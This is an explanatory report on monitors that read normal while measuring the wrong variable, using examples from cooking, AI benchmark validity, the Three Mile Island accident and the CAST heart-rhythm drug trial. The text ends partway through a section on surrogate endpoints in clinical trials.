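# Measuring the wrong variable: how monitoring can report normal while missing what matters

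## What a normal reading does and does not show

Monitoring means taking readings from a machine, a person or a process to find out whether it is in the desired state. Nurses do it with blood pressure cuffs, plant operators with control panels, and software companies with tests and dashboards. Monitoring can fail because an instrument breaks or because people ignore an alarm. It can also fail when the reading is correct but the instrument measures something other than what the user needed to know.

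A cook roasting a joint of pork wants to know whether the middle is cooked. The oven thermometer correctly reads 180°C, but the joint went in half frozen, and after the usual two hours its centre has reached only 45°C. The thermometer measures only the temperature of the air. On most days, that temperature and the cooking time are a decent guide to whether the meat is cooked.

The *target property* is what the user of a monitor wants to know, here whether the middle of the pork is cooked. The *indicator* is the quantity the instrument records, here the air temperature. An indicator that people use in place of a harder-to-measure target property is a *proxy*. *Accuracy* is how closely a reading matches the true value of the indicator, regardless of how the indicator relates to the target property. *Construct validity*, a term from psychology, is how well an indicator measures the target property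 that people take it to measure. The oven thermometer has high accuracy but, for half-frozen pork, poor construct validity. The cook can check the proxy against a *reference measure*, a separate and more direct measure of the target property, such as a probe in the centre of the joint. *False reassurance* is taking a normal reading as evidence that the target property is fine when it is not, as when a cook looks at the oven dial and serves undercooked pork.

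### Four ways a "normal" can be wrong

In the case of the half-frozen pork, the oven thermometer gives an accurate reading of the wrong variable. It could also mislead the cook in other ways. It could be broken, with its needle stuck at 180°C whatever the oven does. It could work but have too small a range. A dial that stops at 250°C shows 250°C in an oven at 300°C, so a cook who wants 250°C notices nothing wrong. Or the threshold could be wrong. A cook who correctly measures 55°C inside a chicken but believes 50°C is enough has an accurate reading of the right variable, but draws the line between "normal" and "abnormal" in the wrong place.

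The remedies differ too. A second oven thermometer exposes the stuck needle, and a dial with a longer scale fixes the range. Somebody can move a bad threshold, though a stricter one usually raises more false alarms as well as catching more trouble. None of these remedies shows whether the pork is cooked. More oven thermometers will only agree with the first, and no threshold on air temperature can separate cooked meat from raw, because the air is at 180°C in both cases. The cook needs a probe, or some other sign that comes from the meat. The rest of this report covers sound readings of the wrong variable, in settings that range from a nuclear control room to the tests that grade AI-written code.

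Nor does a more precise instrument help. The distance between the reading and what the cook wants to know has two parts:

reading − target = (reading − indicator) + (indicator − target)

Suppose an oven thermometer reads 181°C when the air is at 180°C and the centre of the meat is at 45°C. The reading is 136 degrees above the temperature of the meat. Measurement error accounts for 1 degree of that gap, and measuring the air instead of the meat accounts for the other 135. A laboratory thermometer accurate to a hundredth of a degree would remove only the 1-degree error. The same two sources of error exist in other kinds of monitoring, though they can seldom be calculated by subtraction, since heart rate and wellbeing, for example, have no common unit. Calibration, finer scales and more frequent sampling reduce only measurement error. They can even do some harm, because people trust a figure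 with two decimal places more than a wobbling needle.

### How much a normal reading is worth

A normal reading is evidence that things are fine only if it is less likely when things are bad. How much less likely decides how much the user has learned. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the amount:

P(trouble | normal) = P(normal | trouble) × P(trouble) ÷ [P(normal | trouble) × P(trouble) + P(normal | fine) × P(fine)]

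The vertical bar means "given": P(normal | trouble) is the chance of a normal reading given that there is trouble.

Suppose the chance of trouble is 20% before anyone checks the monitor. Out of 1,000 such occasions, 200 involve trouble and 800 do not. A weak monitor might read normal on 95% of the occasions without trouble and 90% of those with it. It would then give 760 normal readings when there is no trouble and 180 when there is. Trouble is therefore present for 180 of the 940 normal readings, or about 19%, so a normal reading lowers the chance of trouble by less than one percentage point.

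A strong monitor might also read normal on 95% of the good occasions, but on only 10% of the bad ones. It would then give 780 normal readings, of which 20, or about 2.6%, would come from bad occasions.

| | Reads normal when things are fine | Reads normal when there is trouble | Chance of trouble after a normal reading | Chance of trouble after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitor | 95% | 90% | 19.1% | 33.3% |
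| Strong monitor | 95% | 10% | 2.6% | 81.8% |

As the last column shows, an alarm from the weak monitor raises the chance of trouble from 20% to 33%, because alarms are twice as common in bad states (10%) as in good ones (5%). A normal reading barely lowers the chance from 20%. So a monitor can have a record of useful alarms, which people remember, and still give them no good reason to relax when it reads normal. Counting alarms and normal readings together, the weak monitor is right on 780 occasions in 1,000, fewer than the 800 it would get right by always reporting normal.

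Repeating a reading of the wrong variable adds little evidence that all is well, because the readings miss the trouble for the same reason. If the oven air is at 180°C at noon and still at 180°C at ten past, the second reading gives the cook no new information about the pork. Ten normal readings from the weak monitor would lower the chance of trouble from 20% to about 13% if they were independent, but with a shared reason for missing it, they can leave the chance at about 19%.

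Both monitors perform identically on the 800 good occasions. They differ only on the other 200, so users can tell which monitor they have only if they have seen trouble before and knew from some reference measure that it was trouble. Someone who has watched a monitor only through quiet months knows the 95% quite well but can't tell whether the other figure is 90% or 10%.

### Why people use proxies, and when proxies fail

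People mostly use proxies for good reasons. Direct measurement may cost too much, take too long, or damage the thing being measured, as cutting the joint open does. Sometimes the target property lies in the future. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) gives the example of an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Other properties, such as anxiety and intelligence, can't be observed directly at all.

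Developers of artificial intelligence rely on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and over 80% relied at least partly on exact matching, which checks whether the model's answer is identical to a stored one. Multiple-choice questions rarely resemble real use, but they are easier and less expensive to score than more realistic free-text answers.

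A proxy works because certain background conditions make it track its target. Oven temperature and cooking time predict how well cooked the meat is as long as the joint is about the usual weight and starts at about the usual temperature. The cook may never have thought about these conditions, since they have always held. When something goes wrong, it is often because a condition like these has changed, so the proxy becomes unreliable just when the user most wants to rely on it.

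Cronbach and Meehl give an example from animal research. An experimenter can measure an animal's hunger by the number of hours since it last ate. But if hunger means a need of the body's tissues, this measure omits how much energy the animal has spent. The omission hardly matters when rats are in identical cages doing nothing in particular, but it matters a great deal when one has run on a wheel all night, because its reading is the same as that of an inactive rat that last ate at the same time.

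Exam questions have the same weakness when developers reuse them to test models. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The problem writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic manageable by hand, so although they didn't intend to raise models' scores, a model's score on those problems does not predict how it will do with larger numbers.

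The usual way of checking a proxy can hide these failures. Suppose an engineer compares a proxy with a reference measure over 1,000 days, of which 990 are ordinary and 10 are bad. The proxy reads correctly on every ordinary day and on one of the bad ones. It agrees with the reference measure 99.1% of the time but misses nine of the ten events it was installed to detect. An overall correlation has the same defect when bad days are rare. A better check is how the proxy performed on the bad days alone, although with only ten of them the result will be uncertain.

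### Construct validity

Checking a proxy is tedious but straightforward when someone can measure the target property directly, as with a probe in the pork. It is harder when no reference measure can be fully trusted, and psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for that situation. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term in the early 1950s while working out what test publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Cronbach and Meehl, who both sat on the committee, then explained the reasoning at length. They argued that investigators must examine construct validity whenever they accept no single criterion as a fully adequate definition of the quality they want to measure.

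In their example, a test, X, correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together perfectly; 0 means no linear relationship.) That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweaty palms. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat at that news too. The investigator therefore checks X against other things that should go with anxiety, and finds correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Correlations with things that should go with ambition, such as social class and vocational aims, turn out to be negligible. These results count against the ambition explanation and give some support to the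 claim about anxiety.

Cronbach and Meehl justify using constructs, rather than correlations alone, on the grounds that a counsellor has to forecast behaviour in "diverse or even unique situations", for which nobody knows the test's correlation with anything. An operator looking at a panel during an accident is in much the same position. The reference measure may also be at fault. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved so much more regular that people stopped treating touch as the standard. If two measures disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong, or whether the idea behind both was confused to begin with.

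AI researchers have applied the concept of construct validity to their own tests. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered at least some evidence of it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected such evidence themselves. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight that had technical problems or barely separated the models, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Two benchmarks that measure the same property should produce similar rankings, and benchmarks for different properties should agree less.

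BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes that developers use to measure bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and a model that reasons well will get the item right even if it is biased elsewhere. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. A good BBQ score is a normal reading, but it may reflect the model's reasoning ability rather than a lack of bias.

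The bias benchmarks agree rather poorly with one another, so one of them can resemble reasoning tests more than it resembles the other bias benchmarks, even if it doesn't resemble reasoning tests very closely. Desai and colleagues also say that their analysis does not account for general ability, which may raise a model's results on many benchmarks at once. But the method does not reclassify every benchmark. The same comparison clearly grouped OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, with other benchmarks of its type. The result supports treating a good BBQ score as weak evidence of low bias, but it does not prove that BBQ is a reasoning test.

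Benchmarks can also agree for reasons other than measuring the same ability. In the same data, a shared scoring format predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed better than a shared subject did. Pooling many benchmarks does not necessarily solve this problem. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined a standard statistical method for extracting underlying abilities from many scores and found that the dominant "ability" it produced appeared to be a proxy for model size.

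### Goodhart's law

Many people first associate misleading measures with *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people or systems gain by doing well on it. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces the first reference to a paper for the bank's Sydney conference in July 1975. In 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more decisions depend on a social statistic, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

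Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls his law as a "jocular footnote". In the early 1970s, the equations economists used to predict the demand for money had failed in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the central bank's preferred definition of money.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure starts out useful and becomes unreliable because of how people respond to it. A wrong variable is unreliable however people respond. The oven thermometer was a poor guide to half-frozen pork before anybody relied on it. Taking away a bonus or keeping the test questions secret can therefore help when people are working towards the number, but does nothing when the number measured the wrong thing from the start. The two problems can also occur together, since a proxy that leaves out part of its target property lets people do well on the measure by working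 only on the part it covers.

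## Three Mile Island: the valve light and the water level

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station near Middletown, Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the crew running its second reactor, TMI-2, relied on two instruments that worked as designed and that nobody was trying to manipulate. A light in the control room went out, so they thought a valve was closed. A gauge showed a tank filling with water, so they thought the reactor had plenty. But the valve was open, and the reactor was losing its cooling water through it. The leak lasted more than two hours and led to severe damage to the core, which holds the reactor's fuel.

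President Jimmy Carter appointed twelve people, chaired by John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), often called the Kemeny Commission, judged that the radiation released would have a negligible effect on people's physical health. The main harm to health was mental stress, which was severe but short-lived. The commission put the direct financial cost at $1 billion to $2 billion, or more if the reactor never ran again.

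### How the reactor is cooled

Uranium fuel in the core heats water, the *coolant*, which is pumped around a closed loop. The coolant passes its heat through metal tubes in the steam generators to a separate supply of water, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. The coolant is far hotter than 100°C but stays liquid because the plant keeps it at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. When the reactor shuts down, radioactive decay in the fuel continues to produce heat, at first about 6% of the normal amount, so the core has to stay under water.

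The *pressurizer* is a tall tank that controls the pressure. A pipe called the surge line joins the bottom of the tank to the loop. Water fills the lower part of the tank, and the steam above it is the only steam that the coolant system normally contains. Heaters raise the pressure by boiling some of the water, and a cold spray lowers it by condensing some of the steam. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens and lets steam out. If the relief valve then fails to close, operators can shut a backup, the *block valve*, on the same line.

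Shortly after 4 a.m. the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. With less heat leaving the loop, the coolant got hotter and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as it should. Eight seconds after the pumps failed, the reactor shut itself down. The pressure dropped, and the relief valve should have closed at thirteen seconds, but it stuck open.

### A light that followed the command

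The light on the control panel depended on the electric power that opened the relief valve. When that power went off, the light went out, and the crew assumed that the valve had shut. The crew needed to know the valve's position, but the light showed only the command sent to it. The light was a usable proxy for the position as long as the valve worked properly.

The light would go out whether the valve closed or stuck open, so a dark light gave the crew no evidence about whether the valve had stuck. It ruled out only the possibility that the control system was still powering the valve open.

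That other failure had happened at the same reactor almost exactly a year before. According to *Safety Injection Occurs at TMI-2*, a record by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, a fault during tests on 29 March 1978 blew some fuses and cut an electrical supply, which made the relief valve open. The control room had no indicator for the valve, so the operators did not realise it had opened. Four minutes later the power came back and the valve closed. In response, the plant's owners changed the design so that the valve would close if it lost power, and installed the light.

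The light would probably have revealed another fault like the one in 1978, when the problem was in the electrical supply and the valve itself moved freely. An NRC memo from May 1978 shows that the agency's regional office had also asked for a review of the valve's control system. Both responses focused on electrical faults rather than on the valve sticking mechanically. The President's Commission counted nine earlier cases of relief valves sticking open at plants with reactors from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. The company had not told its customers about them.

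Other lights on the panel did show valve positions, and the crew missed two of them. These showed that valves on the emergency water supply to the steam generators were closed, blocking the flow. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator overlooked the other. Someone noticed the problem after eight minutes, and an operator opened the valves. The delay added to the confusion but made no significant difference to the outcome. A tidier panel would have prevented this mistake, but it would not have helped with the relief-valve light, which the crew did see.

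### Why the water level rose as the coolant drained away

Operators could not see how much water was in the loop. They normally judged it from the level in the pressurizer, as Anderson (1986), in *Analysis of TMI-2 Pressurizer Level Indications*, explains in a study for the US Department of Energy. If changes in the density of the water are ignored, simple bookkeeping shows why that works on an ordinary day and why it failed on this one:

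water in pressurizer = water in whole system − volume of loop + steam in loop

Here the loop means everything in the coolant system outside the pressurizer, and its volume is fixed. It normally contains no steam, so the last term is zero. If the system loses 1,000 litres, the loop stays full and the pressurizer holds 1,000 litres less. At TMI-2, where the pressurizer had an inner diameter of about 2.1 metres, that would lower the level by about 28 centimetres. Water also expands as it heats, but operators could allow for that. As long as the loop was full of liquid, the level was a good measure of the total.

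Once steam forms in the loop, the pressurizer level depends on both the amount of water in the system and the volume of steam in the loop, so it can rise while the system loses water. Suppose that 20 cubic metres of water have gone but steam now fills 22 cubic metres of the loop. The pressurizer then holds 2 cubic metres more water than before, and its level is about 56 centimetres higher. An operator who still assumes a full loop will conclude that the system has gained water. Similarly, when someone opens a shaken bottle of fizzy drink, bubbles push liquid up the neck even though the bottle holds no more liquid than before.

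The open valve caused both changes. It let coolant out, which lowered the pressure and therefore the boiling point of the remaining coolant. About five and a half minutes into the accident, steam bubbles began to form in the coolant. At those pressures steam takes up more than ten times as much room as the water it came from, so the steam pushed water out of the loop and up the surge line. Normally the steam cushion in the pressurizer would have pushed back, but it was escaping through the valve at the top.

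The water then stayed in the pressurizer and kept the gauge reading high. The surge line dips between the loop and the tank, like the bend under a sink, and steam moving up it limited how much water could drain back down. Anderson cites computer calculations indicating that, if the pressurizer had emptied, its water could have kept the core covered for up to an hour longer.

After the accident, some investigators doubted that the gauge had been right. They suggested that heat had damaged its sensors, or that hydrogen had bubbled out of the water in its measuring lines. The sensor's poor maintenance history gave them some reason for suspicion. Anderson checked these explanations and found that none could have produced the readings. A scale model of a reactor system also behaved in much the same way in a similar accident. He concluded that the gauge had shown the pressurizer's own level correctly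 to within about 4% of the gauge's range.

The level instrument worked but measured the wrong variable. The pressurizer had three independent level sensors, but the extra sensors didn't help because all three measured the same thing.

### How the reading led the crew to cut the cooling

The water level began to rise 48 seconds into the accident, before there was any steam in the loop. The cause was harmless at that stage. The operators had started a pump to add water, and it was supplying more than was escaping through the valve. Then the steam generators boiled dry, and the coolant warmed and expanded. At two minutes the falling pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps, which sent about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the system, and the level kept rising.

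The operators' training had taught them to keep the plant from "going solid", which means filling the pressurizer to the top and losing the steam cushion. Water hardly compresses, so a plant without that cushion is hard to control, and a pressure surge may damage it. Edward Frederick, one of the two operators at the panel, told the commission that the rapidly rising level had made him think too much water was being injected. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, he shut one down and cut the other's flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Later the crew began draining coolant through another pipe.

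From then on the mistake reinforced itself. With so little water coming in, the pressure stayed low and more of the coolant turned to steam. The steam held the level up, which seemed to confirm that the system had too much water. Within 100 minutes the system had lost some 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres), more than a third of its capacity.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | Feedwater pumps stop; the relief valve opens and sticks; its light goes out |
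| 4:02 | Emergency injection starts automatically |
| 4:05 | The crew cuts the injection to less than a tenth |
| 4:06 | The coolant starts to boil |
| 4:11 | An alarm signals high water in the containment building's sump |
| 4:15 | A safety disc on the relief valve's drain tank bursts |
| 4:20 | Neutron detectors read higher than normal |
| Just after 5:00 | The four main coolant pumps begin to shake |
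| 5:14 to 5:41 | The crew stops all four pumps |
| 6:15 | The water has fallen below the top of the core |
| 6:22 | The crew shuts the block valve |
| About 7:20 | The crew restores full injection, for 18 minutes |

The valve had been open for about two hours and twenty-two minutes. That figure is a reconstruction, because nothing directly recorded the position of the block valve. According to the NRC's *Reactor Primary System Behavior from Four to Twenty Hundred March 28, 1979*, analysts worked out the figure from changes in the reactor building's pressure and from temperature alarms on the relief valve's drain pipe. Anderson puts the start of the pressure recovery at 139 minutes, about three minutes earlier.

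### The readings that pointed the other way

The crew had access all morning to the temperature and pressure readings that investigators used to determine when the valve closed. The drain pipe carried the relief valve's discharge to a tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. An open valve would make the pipe hot. One emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as the sign of an open valve, and another told operators to shut the block valve at 130°F (54°C).

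But the relief valve, or another one nearby, had been leaking slightly for some time, and the President's Commission found that the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks. The company had not shut the block valve, so its operators had grown used to a reading that called for action under their own procedure. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered earlier temperatures of just over 200°F. He recalled seeing about 230°F on the morning of the accident and attributing it to heat left over from the valve's brief opening.

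That was a sensible explanation for the first few minutes, because the valve had opened and a hot pipe takes time to cool. It should have become less convincing as the pipe stayed hot, with the recorded temperature reaching 285°F (141°C). But nobody had given the operators adequate information about what to expect after the valve opened, so they had no cooling curve to compare the readings with.

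Water in the sump was more direct evidence of a leak. Frederick took a call reporting more than six feet of water there, and the control-room computer showed the same level. Since he did not know where the water had come from and it might be radioactive, he recommended switching off the pumps that were moving it out of the building. This was a reasonable precaution, but it did not identify the source of the water. The crew likewise responded to rising heat and pressure in the containment building by turning on fans and cooling equipment. When the coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water, the operators stopped them to prevent damage.

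The most informative sign was the low pressure combined with the high level. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, who arrived at about 4:45, later told the commission that he had never seen the two readings conflict like that. "They have always performed consistently," he said. In years of ordinary operation, the level had tracked the amount of coolant. The crew had no experience of the conditions in which it stopped doing so, and they trusted the level over the pressure.

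The operators could have worked out that the coolant was boiling, because the panel showed its temperature and pressure, and the boiling point at any given pressure is known. But as the President's Commission pointed out, no instrument combined the two readings. Someone would have had to think of comparing them, and the operators had no specific training in the dangers of boiling in the core. They were also coping with more than 100 alarms, and the printer that logged the alarms had fallen more than an hour behind.

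It is still unclear who thought of closing the block valve. Leland Rogers, the site representative of Babcock & Wilcox, recalled asking about it during a conference call shortly after 6 a.m. Frederick gave two accounts, one in which a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it and another in which the crew could not think of anything else to try. Closing the valve stopped the leak, but for almost an hour nobody turned the emergency injection back up to replace the lost water. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water.

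### What others already knew

Another crew had made almost the same mistake eighteen months earlier. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because of the rising level. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

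The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the NRC both investigated. The President's Commission quoted a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who wrote that, at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the company urged it to give operators clearer instructions. An NRC official pointed out the same danger in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, independently analysed what happens when the level rises and the pressure falls. His report reached Babcock & Wilcox that April, but the company took nine months to reply.

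None of these warnings reached the utilities that ran the reactors. Mike Derivan, who had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, recalls in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that he recognised the stuck valve from a television report on the Saturday after the accident. He could not believe that the people at Three Mile Island had not known about his plant.

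Their own company might not have passed the news on quickly in any case. At Three Mile Island, staff without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and the summaries could take months to reach the training department, which held one two-hour class a year on the subject.

### Operators, instruments and training

The NRC identified the mistaken inference within days, in a supplement to a bulletin it had issued on 1 April. Assigning blame took longer. Several investigations named operator error as the fundamental cause, because the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had left the emergency injection running. The President's Commission accepted that fact but thought operator error explained too little, given the operators' poor training, confusing procedures and badly designed control room. It wrote that with so many deficiencies, an accident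 like this one was "eventually inevitable".

The earlier event at Davis-Besse is good evidence for the commission's view. Two crews at different plants saw the level rise and both cut back the injection, which is hard to attribute to the failings of a few individuals. At Three Mile Island, managers and engineers who arrived later also struggled to understand what was happening. The engineers who issued the warnings had foreseen that operators were likely to make this mistake.

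The operators at Davis-Besse found the open valve in 20 minutes, which is also a reason not to excuse the TMI-2 crew entirely. The misleading light and water level explain very well why the crew went wrong in the first few minutes, but they explain less well the next two hours, when the hot pipe, flooded sump and low pressure all indicated a leak. Training and procedures seem more important for that period. A crew who understood that steam in the loop could raise the water level could have reconciled readings that otherwise made no sense.

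The level gauge probably did more harm than the valve light. If only the light had misled the operators, they would still have left the injection running, and the core would have survived. The core would also have survived if the light had shown the valve's true position and the operators had responded by shutting the block valve early.

The NRC commissioned its own special inquiry under Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, which reported in January 1980. It too attributed much of the operators' error to things outside their control, including poor training and misleading instruments. Rogovin's group thought the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management rather than hardware.

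### The instruments that followed

The President's Commission believed that a few inexpensive changes to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. In November 1980 the NRC set out its requirements for plants in NUREG-0737, and two of the items cover measurements that the TMI-2 crew had lacked.

The NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* explains that Item II.D.3 called for every licensed plant, and every applicant for an operating licence, to show relief and safety valve positions in the control room. The signal has to come from a reliable detector of the valve's position or a reliable sign of flow in the discharge pipe. Measuring the flow has an advantage because operators most need to know whether coolant is escaping, and a valve can leak even when it is nominally shut.

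Item II.F.2 covers instruments for detecting inadequate core cooling. These include thermometers where the coolant leaves the core and, in many plants, instruments that measure the water in the reactor vessel. A meter also shows how far the coolant is below its boiling point at the current pressure. While that margin is comfortably above zero, the loop should be full of liquid and the pressurizer level is a fair guide to how much coolant the system holds. As the margin approaches zero, operators know they can no longer rely on the pressurizer level.

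## Heart-rhythm drugs that fixed the heartbeat and raised deaths

Heart doctors in the 1980s gave patients drugs to make their heartbeat more regular, and took a more regular recording as a sign that the patient was less likely to die. Like the Three Mile Island operators, who used the pressurizer level to judge how much water the reactor had, they were relying on a proxy. When researchers later compared deaths in a large trial, more than twice as many patients had died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

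### Why doctors treated the extra beats

A heart attack, or *myocardial infarction*, damages the heart muscle. In the 1980s, about 8 to 15% of patients who recovered from one died within a year, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's official record. About half of those deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed that an *arrhythmia*, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm, caused them.

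Many heart attack survivors have extra beats, often unnoticed, that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) notes that people with these arrhythmias have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications. A causal link was plausible because an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver instead of pumping, and the patient soon dies unless someone restores the rhythm.

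Doctors could count the extra beats with a Holter monitor, a wearable recorder. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, reduced the count very effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for dangerous or troublesome arrhythmias, but doctors also prescribed them widely for extra beats that caused no symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989. The drugs could also cause arrhythmias, a risk that advertisements in medical journals had played down.

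### The trial

Earlier trials gave some reason for doubt. Beta-blockers, an older class of heart drug, reduced deaths after a heart attack, but they do much more than steady the rhythm. No trial of any other rhythm drug had shown a significant benefit, though most of those trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute therefore ran a pilot study of 500 patients. It showed that a larger trial was practical but was too small to measure any effect on deaths.

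The full Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in June 1987 at 27 centres. It recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Every patient first took a real drug, and doctors used Holter recordings to adjust the treatment. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that by the end of March 1989, encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). Only those patients entered the randomised phase, in which chance decided whether each one continued on the drug or switched to a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

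This design favoured the drugs, because it randomised only patients whose recordings showed that the drugs had suppressed their extra beats. The patients on placebo had just stopped a treatment that was working by the usual standard, and their extra beats presumably came back. Anyone who compared the two groups' recordings would have expected the drug group to live longer.

On 11 April 1989 a safety board independent of the researchers and manufacturers reviewed the interim results. It was surprised to find that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The trial stopped both drugs that month. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months.

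| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The death rate was 2.4 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (8.3% versus 3.5%), or one additional death for about every 21 patients treated. The researchers continued to test moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped early because too many patients were dying in their first two weeks on it.

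### Why doctors had not noticed

A doctor who prescribed flecainide saw patients' heart-rhythm recordings improve. Some patients died, but the death rate of 8.3% over ten months, or about 10% a year, was within the 8 to 15% that doctors expected in the year after a heart attack. Only comparison with the placebo group showed that these patients would have died at less than half that rate without the drug. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990) points out that the manufacturers' records, which covered more than 3,000 patients, had shown no sign of the danger.

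Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, so a doctor who watched for these instead of relying on the Holter recording would still have found nothing wrong.

Comparing patients who responded to the drugs with patients who did not would have been even more misleading. *Events in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* (1991) compared 942 patients on placebo with 318 who survived the first phase but never entered the randomised one. Among those on placebo, 4% died or needed resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, against 8.5% of the others. Everyone on placebo had earlier responded to a drug, so a good response seems to have identified patients who were likely to survive even after they stopped taking it. A clinic that kept all its responders on the drug could have seen them outlive its other patients and wrongly concluded that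 the drug was the reason.

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Doctors reasoned that because extra heartbeats predict death, a drug that removes them should prevent deaths. That follows only if the extra beats help cause the deaths and the drug has no other effect that matters.

In one, the extra beats are only a marker. The heart attack leaves damaged muscle, which produces extra beats and, separately, makes a fatal arrhythmia more likely:

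damage → extra beats

damage → death

drug → fewer extra beats

The irregular beats predict death because the same heart damage causes both, but a drug that removes the beats does not repair the damage.

In the other structure the extra beats really do cause some deaths, but the drug also affects survival by a second path:

drug → fewer extra beats → fewer deaths

drug → new dangerous rhythm → more deaths

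Whether patients live longer then depends on which path has the larger effect, and a Holter count of extra beats captures only the first.

CAST's results help to choose between these explanations. If the extra beats had been only a marker and the drugs had done nothing but suppress them, the two groups would have died at the same rate. The excess deaths mean that the drugs did harm in some other way. The trial cannot show whether suppressing the beats also did any good. If suppression saved one patient in 100, the drugs must have killed nearly six in 100 to produce the difference of nearly five. Maloney suggested that a drug might turn harmless extra beats into a lethal fast rhythm, or make fibrillation more likely when the heart was short of blood. The researchers had still not established the mechanism when they published their final results.

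Beta-blockers lengthened life after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. A doctor who judged them by the Holter recording would have made the opposite error and underrated them.

The Holter monitor counted extra beats accurately, and the count was a reasonable guide to which untreated patients were in danger. But it had poor construct validity as a measure of whether treatment had made a patient safer. This differs from Goodhart's law as usually described, because the count could stop predicting deaths even if no one was rewarded for a good recording. Commercial incentives did contribute to doctors' wide use of the drugs, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's argument that the episode was a case of massive sponsorship bias. Marketing may well explain much of that use, but it does not explain the whole mistake, since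 the deaths also surprised a safety board that had no commercial interest in the drugs.

### Surrogate endpoints and the Prentice criterion

An *endpoint* is the result researchers use to judge a treatment in a clinical trial. A *surrogate endpoint* is a laboratory measurement or physical sign that they use in place of an outcome such as how patients feel or function, or how long they live. Tumour size, cholesterol and blood pressure are common examples. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper, because researchers don't have to wait for enough patients to fall ill or die.

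"A correlate does not a surrogate make," Fleming and DeMets wrote. An indicator that predicts the outcome is enough for picking out high-risk patients. To judge a treatment by that indicator, researchers need to know that the treatment's effect on the indicator predicts its effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger requirement.

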